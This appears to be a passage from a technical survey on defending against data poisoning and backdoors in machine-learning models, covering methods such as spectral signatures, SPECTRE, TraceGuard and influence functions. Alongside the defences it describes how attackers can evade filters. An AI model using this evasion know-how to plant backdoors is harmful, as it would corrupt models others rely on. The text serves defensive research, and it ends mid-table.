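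*Confusion training* removes what a model has learned about clean images but keeps the backdoor. The defender needs a trusted set of clean images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

1. Train a model normally on the suspect data, so that it learns both the real classes and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on batches of suspect data mixed with trusted images that carry random wrong labels. Give the wrong labels more weight, and draw new ones at every step so that the model cannot memorize them.
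3. Discard the suspect examples with the highest loss and repeat step 2 on the rest, which contain a growing share of poison.
4. Flag every training example whose label the final model still predicts.

Training on trusted images with wrong labels stops the model from associating, say, the shape of a ship with the label "ship". None of the trusted images contains the trigger, so the model still associates the trigger with the attacker's label. If the model still predicts the label an example has in the dataset, that is a sign that the example is poisoned. To reduce false alarms, Qi and colleagues flag examples only in classes that a separate clustering test marks as possible targets.

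Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, confusion training removed at least 96% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones. It removed 2.2% of the images when none were poisoned. Even at these false positive rates, most of the removed images can be clean when poison is rare. With 150 poisoned images among 50,000, removing 96% of the poisoned images and 3.5% of the clean ones would delete about 1,900 images, of which only 8% would be poisoned.

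Pan and colleagues found that confusion training needed careful tuning and that its performance changed with the poison rate. It also fails when the trigger is closely tied to the real features of the target class, because the wrong labels then weaken the backdoor too. Their alternative, ASSET, alternately lowers a loss on trusted clean examples and raises the same loss on the suspect set. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean examples in the suspect set, but poisoned examples are affected mainly by the second step, so they end up with high loss. The loss can be the variance of the model's raw class scores, which requires no labels, so the method also works on unlabeled images.

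This simple version fails if poison is rare, because clean examples then dominate the step that raises the loss. It also fails if the model learns the poison slowly, because the longer training lets the model memorize both sets, and every suspect example ends up with high loss. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step in which a small network learns to tell a batch of trusted examples from a batch of suspect ones, using features from a model trained on the suspect data. Clean suspect examples look like the trusted ones, so the network cannot classify them confidently, and the suspect examples it is most confident about are likely to be poisoned. The defender then raises the loss only on those.

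To set the final threshold, ASSET ignores the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the rest, and removes any example that would be extremely unlikely under that curve. This assumes that less than half the data is poisoned. With 1,000 unlabeled trusted images, ASSET was the only detector in the comparison that found the slowly learned clean-label backdoor.

Pan and colleagues support their approach with a theorem which implies that a perfect detector exists whenever poisoned examples could never occur naturally, but this does not guarantee that a defender can find it with 1,000 trusted examples. Poisoned text can also fail to meet the theorem's condition. Wan and colleagues made their clean-label poison by inserting the trigger phrase into genuine positive texts, and an honest user could have written many of the resulting texts.

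### Reading the loss curves

A defender can save the loss on every example before training and after each epoch, then rank the examples by loss and inspect both ends of the ranking. Plotting separate curves for clean and poisoned examples, as these researchers did, requires already knowing which are which. The average loss over the whole set is of little use because a few hundred poisoned examples barely change it. If a trusted set is available, mixing it into the training data shows how quickly the model learns examples known to be clean. Keeping the trusted examples out of training would make the comparison misleading, because a model usually has lower loss on examples it has trained on.

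If the model learns the poison early, a group of examples will have nearly zero loss in the first few epochs, while the loss on trusted examples is still high. The group should mostly share one label and some visible feature, such as a patch or a phrase. Exact duplicates and very easy clean examples also have low loss, so someone has to inspect the group before acting on it. If the shared feature has nothing to do with the label, the defender can isolate the group and either make the model unlearn it or search for other examples with the same feature.

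Poisoned examples that the model learns late form a group whose loss is still high when validation accuracy has nearly stopped rising. Accidental labeling errors and rare clean examples also have high loss at that point, but they rarely share a phrase or a target label. The best time to score the data is around when accuracy levels off. A defender should compare several checkpoints, because the filter in Wan and colleagues' experiment went from useful to useless within four epochs.

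A defender can also plant some poison in a copy of the data and see where it falls in the loss ranking. If it collects at one end, the defender can remove that end to counter this kind of attack. If deleting half of the data by loss removes about half of the planted examples at every checkpoint, neither high nor low loss identifies them. The defender then needs a different score, such as isolation in gradient space, or a method such as ASSET that induces a difference between poisoned and clean examples. The test covers only the kinds of poison the defender thought to plant, and an attacker who expects a loss filter can design poisoned examples with ordinary loss.

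## Clustering and spectral tests on a model's internal features

Loss is a single number, so two examples with the same label and the same loss can still have very different internal features. A backdoored street-sign model classifies both an ordinary speed limit sign and a stop sign with a patch as "speed limit", but it relies on the printed number for the first and on the patch for the second. Some filters therefore compare the features of all the training examples that share a label and look for a group whose features differ from the rest.

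### Why poisoned examples may form their own group

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that these filters assume clean and poisoned examples form separate clusters in the model's feature space within the class the attacker is targeting, while the examples in every other class form a single cluster. If both assumptions hold, a filter can find the targeted class by checking which one splits, then delete the poisoned cluster.

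They give two possible reasons for the separation. Suppose the attacker puts a patch on pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". To classify these pictures as deer, the model has to give the patch more weight than the wheels and windows, so it may learn an unusually strong signal that appears only in poisoned examples. The model may also learn the patch as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognizes real deer, in which case its internal features for the poisoned pictures and for real deer need not be similar.

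Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give a third reason. A poisoned truck still looks like a truck, and the model must distinguish trucks from deer to classify clean images correctly. They tested this by merging the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The features of the poisoned digits lay close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another, since training had never required the model to distinguish them.

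Poisoned examples do not always separate from clean ones in a model's features. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a trigger as subtle as a single pixel can leave poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images mixed together. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had features close to those of the target class. A spectral filter set to flag 135 of 800 images found none of the 100 poisoned ones for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers specified which class to search. Attackers can also design poison to remove the separation.

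### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method requires no trusted clean set.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by class and reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values vary independently of one another.
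4. Split each class into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centers and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide which clusters, if any, are poisoned.
6. Delete the poisoned examples and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training.

Too many features would weaken the comparison, as with the distance filters. The exact number of components matters less, since 6, 10 and 14 gave roughly equal results.

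Step 5 is necessary because 2-means splits every class in two, poisoned or not. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. *Exclusionary reclassification* trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's examples. The defender divides the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. For the *relative size* test, the defender estimates the largest share of a class that an attacker could poison, and flags a cluster that makes up a smaller share than that. The *silhouette score* measures how cleanly the two clusters separate by comparing each example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one.

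They tried all three on ten classes from two image datasets and one set of film reviews, with and without poison.

| Test | Range in poisoned classes | Range in clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusionary reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only exclusionary reclassification left a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes, but it requires an additional training run. It also relies on the poisoned examples being mislabeled. A model trained without a set of clean-label poisoned images would probably still give them their stated label, so they would pass the test.

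In these 2018 experiments, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, 2-means put 99.97% of the examples in the correct cluster, compared with 58.6% when run on the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on negative film reviews with 10%. It also worked on a class that mixed many kinds of warning sign. For the digits with 33% poison, Chen and colleagues corrected the labels of the poisoned images and continued training. The model's error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% in each class to at most 1.6%. This took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch.

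A person can check a cluster before deleting it. In the film-review test, one of the two clusters of "negative" reviews had 479 members, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature, "travelerthehorse". For images, the defender can average the pictures in a cluster or lay them out as a mosaic. In the traffic-sign test, this showed stop signs with a sticker on them.

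In all of these tests, about a tenth of the class or more was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later also found the silhouette score unreliable. Sets of clean images often scored as high as sets that included images with triggers, and many scored higher. That test was unusually hard because the triggers exploited weaknesses in unpoisoned models, so nothing in training had pushed the models to represent those images separately. But the high scores on clean images would also cause false alarms in an ordinary training set.

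### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for a direction in feature space instead of a cluster. If a group of poisoned examples lies far from the rest of its class, it increases the class's spread in that direction. The defender finds the direction in which the class is most spread out and removes the examples farthest along it.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
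2. For each class, compute the features $R(x_i)$ of every example and their average $\hat{R}$.
3. Subtract the average from each example's features, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, the direction of greatest spread.
5. Score each example by its squared position along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

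6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Retrain from scratch on what is left.

The SVD filter described earlier scores an example by the part of it that lies outside the top directions, whereas this method scores it by its position along the top direction. Tran and colleagues used features from a late layer of the network because the trigger's signal was too weak to detect in the raw images. The length of an example's feature vector also did not separate poisoned examples from clean ones well.

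They tested the method in 2018 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, equal to 5% or 10% of its clean images but only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The table shows some of the results.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
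|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

After retraining, the success rates were within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistakes by chance. In the first row, 57 poisoned images were too few to keep the backdoor working. The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean images more varied.

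Precision was low because the method filters every class, including those without poison. A defender who expects 500 poisoned images removes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these can be poisoned, so precision is no higher than 6.7%, and the false positive rate is at least 14%. Even so, accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93%.

### When ordinary variation hides the poison

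Suppose the clean examples in a class have variance 1 in every direction. Poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and vary by the same amount around a point at distance $\delta$ from the clean average. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class is

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$$

With 5% poison at distance 5, the variance along the line to the poison is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 25 \approx 2.19$. The variance in every other direction is still 1, so the top singular vector points along that line. In that direction, the poisoned examples lie about 4.75 from the average of the whole class, and the clean ones lie about 0.25 on the other side. If both groups follow a bell curve, removing every example more than 2.5 from the average deletes about 99% of the poison and 1.5% of the clean examples.

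With 0.5% poison at the same distance, the variance in the poison's direction is only about 1.12. Real classes don't vary equally in all directions; if they did, this would still be the largest variance. Suppose the clean examples have variance 2 in some other direction, perhaps because some deer stand in snow and others in a forest. The top singular vector then points from snow to forest, and the poisoned examples get ordinary scores. The filter deletes deer with extreme backgrounds and leaves nearly all the poison. With 5% poison, the poison's direction would have had the largest variance, at 2.19 against 2.

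Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition, the top direction accounts for at least two thirds of the squared distance between the groups' averages. Some cutoff along that direction then has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it.

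The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With variance 1 and 5% poison, it requires a distance of about 11, although 5 was enough in the example. The requirement is stricter because the proof covers groups of any shape, not only bell curves. Under the formula, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 makes the required distance ten times larger, so rarer poison is harder to find. A defender cannot check the condition directly, because that requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

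### SPECTRE: rescaling the features first

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that real poison often lies in directions where clean examples vary little. It therefore uses *whitening*, which rescales the features so that clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the deer example, whitening reduces the variance in the snow-to-forest direction from 2 to 1. The poison direction, at 1.12, then has the largest variance, so the filter can find it.

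Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, a matrix that records how the features vary and how they vary together. If the defender computes it from the mixed data, whitening also shrinks the variance along the poison's direction from 1.12 to 1. Every direction then has the same variance, so the top one is effectively random, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains. SPECTRE instead estimates both the mean and the covariance with a robust estimator, the error-tolerant kind described earlier.

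That estimator is guaranteed to be accurate only if the clean examples follow a multidimensional bell curve and there are enough of them. The number needed grows with the square of the number of features. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class for 4,096 features, which is far too few, so their method first reduces the number of features.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and extract the features of the class under suspicion.
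2. Center the features and keep only the top $k$ singular directions.
3. Estimate the clean mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ robustly.
4. Whiten each example's reduced features $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h - \hat{\mu})$$

5. Score each example with the QUE score (short for "quantum entropy") explained below.
6. Remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples and retrain.

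A spectral score that uses only the top direction can miss poison spread over several directions. A score that uses the whole length of $\tilde{h}$ gives equal weight to directions that contain no poison. The QUE score is a compromise:

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^\top Q\,\tilde{h}}{\text{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, including the poisoned ones. $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which their variance exceeds 1, where poison may be adding to the spread. At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the squared position along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, this setting left none in the data, while scoring by the top direction alone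 left 118.

No single value of $k$ worked for every attack. An attack with 500 poisoned images required $k$ of at most 55, while one with 31 required at least 85. SPECTRE therefore tries many values on every class. For each, it removes the suspects, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the remaining examples, and averages the QUE scores. A high average suggests that the removed examples were unusual, so SPECTRE selects the class and $k$ with the highest average. This search found the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, it always picks a class, so a defender cannot use it alone to determine whether the data are poisoned.

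Hayase and colleagues compared the three filters on CIFAR-10, using pictures of trucks labeled "deer" as the poisoned examples. The trigger was either one colored pixel or a faint periodic pattern across the image. The clustering filter was a variant that removed random images from a suspect cluster chosen with an oracle's help. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No filter | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
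|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Pattern, 500 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Pattern, 125 | 91.2% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

Filtering by spectral signatures made the pixel-trigger attack with 125 poisoned images more successful, because it removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones. It also failed with 250 poisoned images, although Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded at that number with other triggers and pairs of classes. A defender therefore cannot assume that a filter that worked against one attack will work against another at the same poison rate.

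SPECTRE also removed all the poison in nine tests with clean-label backdoors. In one of those tests, which had 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 1 of the images and clustering removed 17.

Whitening accounts for much of the improvement. SPECTRE removed 248 of 250 poisoned images with the periodic pattern. It removed 105 when Hayase and colleagues whitened with the ordinary covariance, and only 2 without whitening. The method needs an estimate of the poison rate, and it can only amplify an existing separation between poisoned and clean examples.

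*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-tunes the older spectral method for models that process source code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the training data succeeded every time.

### TraceGuard: comparing ranks in image-text data

Clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE compare examples that share a class label, which captioned images lack. They also require a model trained on the suspect data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by using CLIP, a public model with one encoder for images and another for text. It keeps both encoders fixed, so neither is trained on the suspect data.

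Without that training, TraceGuard cannot rely on a backdoored model to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. It assumes that a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model in the same direction to change its behavior, so the examples probably share a pattern. For example, an attacker might attach the same product name to many unrelated photographs. Each photograph and its caption could look plausible together, but the captions would resemble one another more than the photographs do. TraceGuard measures six features of each example.

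| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text neighbor support | Similarity between the example's caption and the captions of its 10 nearest images | Low |
| Text-to-image neighbor support | Similarity between the example's image and the images of its 10 nearest captions | Low |
| Neighbor disagreement | Difference between the examples reached through image neighbors and then text neighbors, and those reached in the opposite order | High |
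| Image-text support gap | How much less similar the nearest neighbors by image or text are in the other medium | High |
| Text-span frequency | Share of the whole dataset that contains the most common phrase in the caption | High |
| Text-span erasure gain | Increase in image-to-text support when one phrase is deleted from the caption | High |

Unusual but honest examples can have extreme values too, so the filter looks for agreement between features.

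1. Convert each feature to a percentile rank and combine the six into five rankings.
2. Count how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%.
3. Choose as a base the ranking whose top examples also rank highly in the others.
4. Try cutoffs from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each share $p$, compute the contrast $c$, the average count from step 2 above the cutoff minus the average below it. Among cutoffs with a contrast of at least 1, choose the one that maximizes $p(c - 2)$.
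5. Look for a phrase, or a few phrases, common among the suspects but rare in the whole dataset, and form an alternative set from all the examples that contain them. If there are none, look for a sharp drop in a feature's values near the top of its ranking and take only the examples above it.
6. Remove the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the original suspects if no alternative qualifies.

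The formula in step 4 favors a larger set when the contrast is above 2 and usually a smaller one when it is below 2. The defender doesn't have to estimate the poison rate. Step 5 can correct a poor initial choice. On MP-Nav, an attack that links one concept to another, step 5 raised the share of poison removed from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

Across 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter that removed the largest share of poison uses a multimodal language model to check images against their text. It removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 setups, the measured attack effect was at most 1% after training on the data TraceGuard had filtered, although in one of these the attack had barely worked before filtering. Keeping the rankings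 separate was important, because when Li, Xiao and colleagues averaged all six ranks and removed the same number of examples, attacks succeeded between 24% and 100% of the time in five tests.

A simpler filter, which removes the image-caption pairs with the lowest CLIP similarity, worked as well as TraceGuard against some attacks. It caught all the poison in one basic targeted attack and 97.4% in a patch backdoor, with about the same false positive rate. But it caught none of the poison from MP-Nav or Shadowcast, two attacks that keep each pair plausible, while TraceGuard caught all of it.

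High average recall did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, a caption-based attack, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard detected left a success rate of 79.0%, compared with 1.6% after removing all the poison. TraceGuard also missed the poison from BadCLIP++, another attack, at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, so it does not reliably detect rare poison. An attacker who knew the filter and varied the wording of the captions reduced recall on one attack to 12.7%.

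TraceGuard also deleted data from datasets without any poison, removing 5–10% of the examples when they all came from one source and 20% when they came from several. Clean captions also repeat phrases, and a mixture of sources naturally contains groups that differ from one another. The method always removes something, because it falls back on the smallest cutoff when no contrast is large enough. A defender therefore cannot treat a removal as evidence of an attack, and should check whether one source is losing far more examples than the others.

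## Tracing bad behavior to training examples with influence functions

An unusual distance, loss or gradient makes an example suspicious, but it doesn't show that the example did harm. The direct way to find out is to train the model with and without the example and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues used this comparison in a 2008 defense for spam filters called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new email, the defender trains small spam filters with and without it and tests them on emails whose labels are known. If adding the email causes noticeably more mistakes, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

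This test can catch an email that damages the spam filter generally, but not one meant to block a single future message, because that message isn't among the test emails. It can also miss poisoned examples that duplicate one another's effect, since removing one leaves the others in place. A training set of 50,000 examples would also need 50,000 extra training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result of each run without retraining the model.

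### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and minimize again:

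$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's own term in the average, which amounts to removing it. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

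Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule turns this change in the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on the training example, describes how strongly the example pushes on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves them further in directions where the average loss is flatter, because the rest of the data constrains them less there. The first factor describes how much that change affects the loss on the test example.

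For example, a model might predict every delivery time with a single number $\theta$, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. Nine clean records give 20 minutes and a planted one gives 30, so training sets $\theta$ to their average, 21. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H = 1$. The planted record's gradient is $21 - 30 = -9$, and each clean record's is $21 - 20 = 1$. A later delivery takes 18 minutes, which gives a loss of 4.5 and a gradient of $21 - 18 = 3$.

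The planted record's influence on that loss is $-(3)(1)(-9) = 27$. Removing it means $\epsilon = -1/10$, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 2.7, to 1.8. Actual retraining moves $\theta$ to 20 and the loss to 2.0. An honest record's influence is $-3$, so removing one should raise the loss to 4.8, and retraining gives 4.84. The estimates are slightly off because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly, but they correctly identify the planted record.

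A positive score here means that the example raises the loss on the correct answer. Defenders tracing an attack often measure the loss on the model's wrong answer instead. Poison lowers that loss, so researchers usually flip the sign. The rest of this section follows that convention, so a high score means that the example supports the output under investigation.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Their loss may curve downward in some directions, and its Hessian $H$ may have no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which replaces $H$ with an approximation $G$ that has no negative eigenvalues and adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. The matrix $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse, but the resulting score is no longer an exact estimate of what retraining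 would do.

### Cheaper approximations

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes or inverts it directly. LiSSA approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient iteratively, often over thousands of steps. EK-FAC approximates each layer's share of the Hessian separately by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

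TracIn drops the Hessian altogether and follows training instead. One training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. That lowers the loss on the output under investigation by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients, so examples that push the parameters in the same direction as the output score highly. A common version, TracInCP, adds up these products over a set $T$ of checkpoints saved during training, where $b$ is the number of examples per step:

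$$\sum_{t \in T} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \left\langle \nabla L(z, \theta_t),\ \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \right\rangle$$

### Why raw scores overlook well-learned poison

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested these estimators on a problem designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the added images split zeros about evenly between the two classes, while networks trained with them classified every zero as an airplane, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four estimators consistently ranked those images among the five most influential examples for a new zero, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

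The cause is the size of the gradients. For a two-class model that gives the correct label probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output has size $1 - p$. An ambiguous frog with $p = 0.6$ has a gradient of 0.4, while a zero with $p = 0.9999$ has a gradient of 0.0001, so the zero's raw score is 4,000 times smaller, all else being equal. The zeros had such low loss because there were 150 of them, all alike, and each made the others easier to learn. As a result, the poisoned examples that are most effective as a group get the lowest individual scores. TracInCP did better than influence functions because it includes checkpoints from early in training, before the model had learned the zeros.

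Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide every gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they named GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \cos\!\left( \nabla L(z, \theta_t),\ \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \right)$$

With this correction, the top five examples were consistently zeros. A second version rescales each layer separately. In one test, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could outweigh evidence in the layers between them.

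They then tried four published attacks, each time giving the estimator one input that the attack had successfully targeted. The text attack added 50 poisoned sentences to the 67,349 clean ones used to fine-tune a language model with 125 million parameters. The renormalized scores separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly for this attack and for a backdoor in a speech recognizer. In two attacks on image classifiers, the renormalized scores found most of the poison and did much better than the uncorrected scores. In one of these, the convex polytope attack, GAS ranked the poison more precisely than Deep k-NN because it looked only for examples that supported one particular mistake.

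### Starting from a known bad output

Influence functions can only trace bad behavior from a known bad output, because the formula requires a test example. A defender who has just collected a dataset and seen no misbehavior can't use them to screen it, as they could with a distance filter. To trace a backdoor, the defender needs at least one input that contains the trigger, which ordinary testing is unlikely to produce.

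The defender can also use such an output to set the threshold. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the training examples with exceptionally high influence on the misclassified input, retrain, and check whether the model still makes the mistake. If it does, they recompute the influence and remove more, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate. The procedure always ends with the traced input classified differently, but some poisoned examples may remain, and an attacker could plant examples that cause excessive deletion. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting the amount removed and having a person investigate if the procedure would exceed that limit.

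The FIT framework also relaxes the starting requirement slightly. It searches a set of inputs the defender is worried about for any that an attacker may have targeted.

1. Compute the influence of every training example on each input in the collection.
2. For each input, subtract the median influence and divide by a measure of spread that outliers cannot distort.
3. Record the $\kappa$-th largest value. A normal prediction draws weak support from many examples, while a targeted one has an unusual number of very strong supporters.
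4. Rank the inputs by that value and investigate the highest.

Attacks with fewer than $\kappa$ poisoned examples are much harder to detect with FIT. The targeted input also has to be in the collection, so FIT helps defenders who log real inputs and suspect that some were attacks, but does little for those who have only the training data.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) traces an attack after it has succeeded. The method starts with one observed misclassification and eliminates training examples instead of ranking them. It groups the examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model unlearn one group. If the misclassification persists, the method rules out that group and divides the rest again, until only the examples responsible for the attack remain. Testing whole groups avoids the weakness of leave-one-out comparisons, in which the remaining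 poison hides the effect of removing a single example. The paper reports precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across backdoor and clean-label attacks.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends forensics to models that many participants train together without sharing their data. The investigator can't examine individual examples, so they trace the bad behavior to participants instead.

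### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender without a known bad output cannot, in general, find backdoors by looking for suspicious patterns in the data, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label and nothing in the data shows whether an attacker put it there.

They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to another picture then made the trained model lean toward "cat". The poisoned images looked plausible, and an honest dataset could also contain cats in hats. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph still made the model answer "tennis ball", so the ball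 worked as a trigger that no attacker had planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* provides further examples. In one unpoisoned image classifier, its search found a working patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth the size of one that an attacker had trained into another model.

Every filter relies on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker who breaks that assumption gets past the filter. Activation clustering and the spectral methods assume that poisoned examples have separate internal features. Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, which may be false for clean-label poison. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is an object like a hat.

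Khaddaj and colleagues add an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example with the feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. If $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ of them, the feature's strength is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

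A few more pictures of a rare dog breed help the model recognize that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas a few more pictures with grass change very little. An attacker's needs partly justify the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. The model should not respond to the trigger when trained without poison, but should respond reliably when trained with all of it, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to ignore it.

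The method looks for the group of examples that most strongly support one another.

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and record each model's output on every example.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which other examples were in the subset. The weights, known as a datamodel, are a form of influence measured by actual retraining.
3. Search for sets of examples whose weights on one another add up to the largest total. An exact search would take too long, so start from a random set and swap examples in and out while the total improves. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several set sizes.
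4. Score each example by how often it ends up in the final sets, and remove the highest-scoring ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight attack setups. For four of them, the table shows the retrained model's accuracy on images that contain the trigger. High accuracy means the trigger no longer works.

| Attack and poison rate | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
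|---|---|---|---|---|---|
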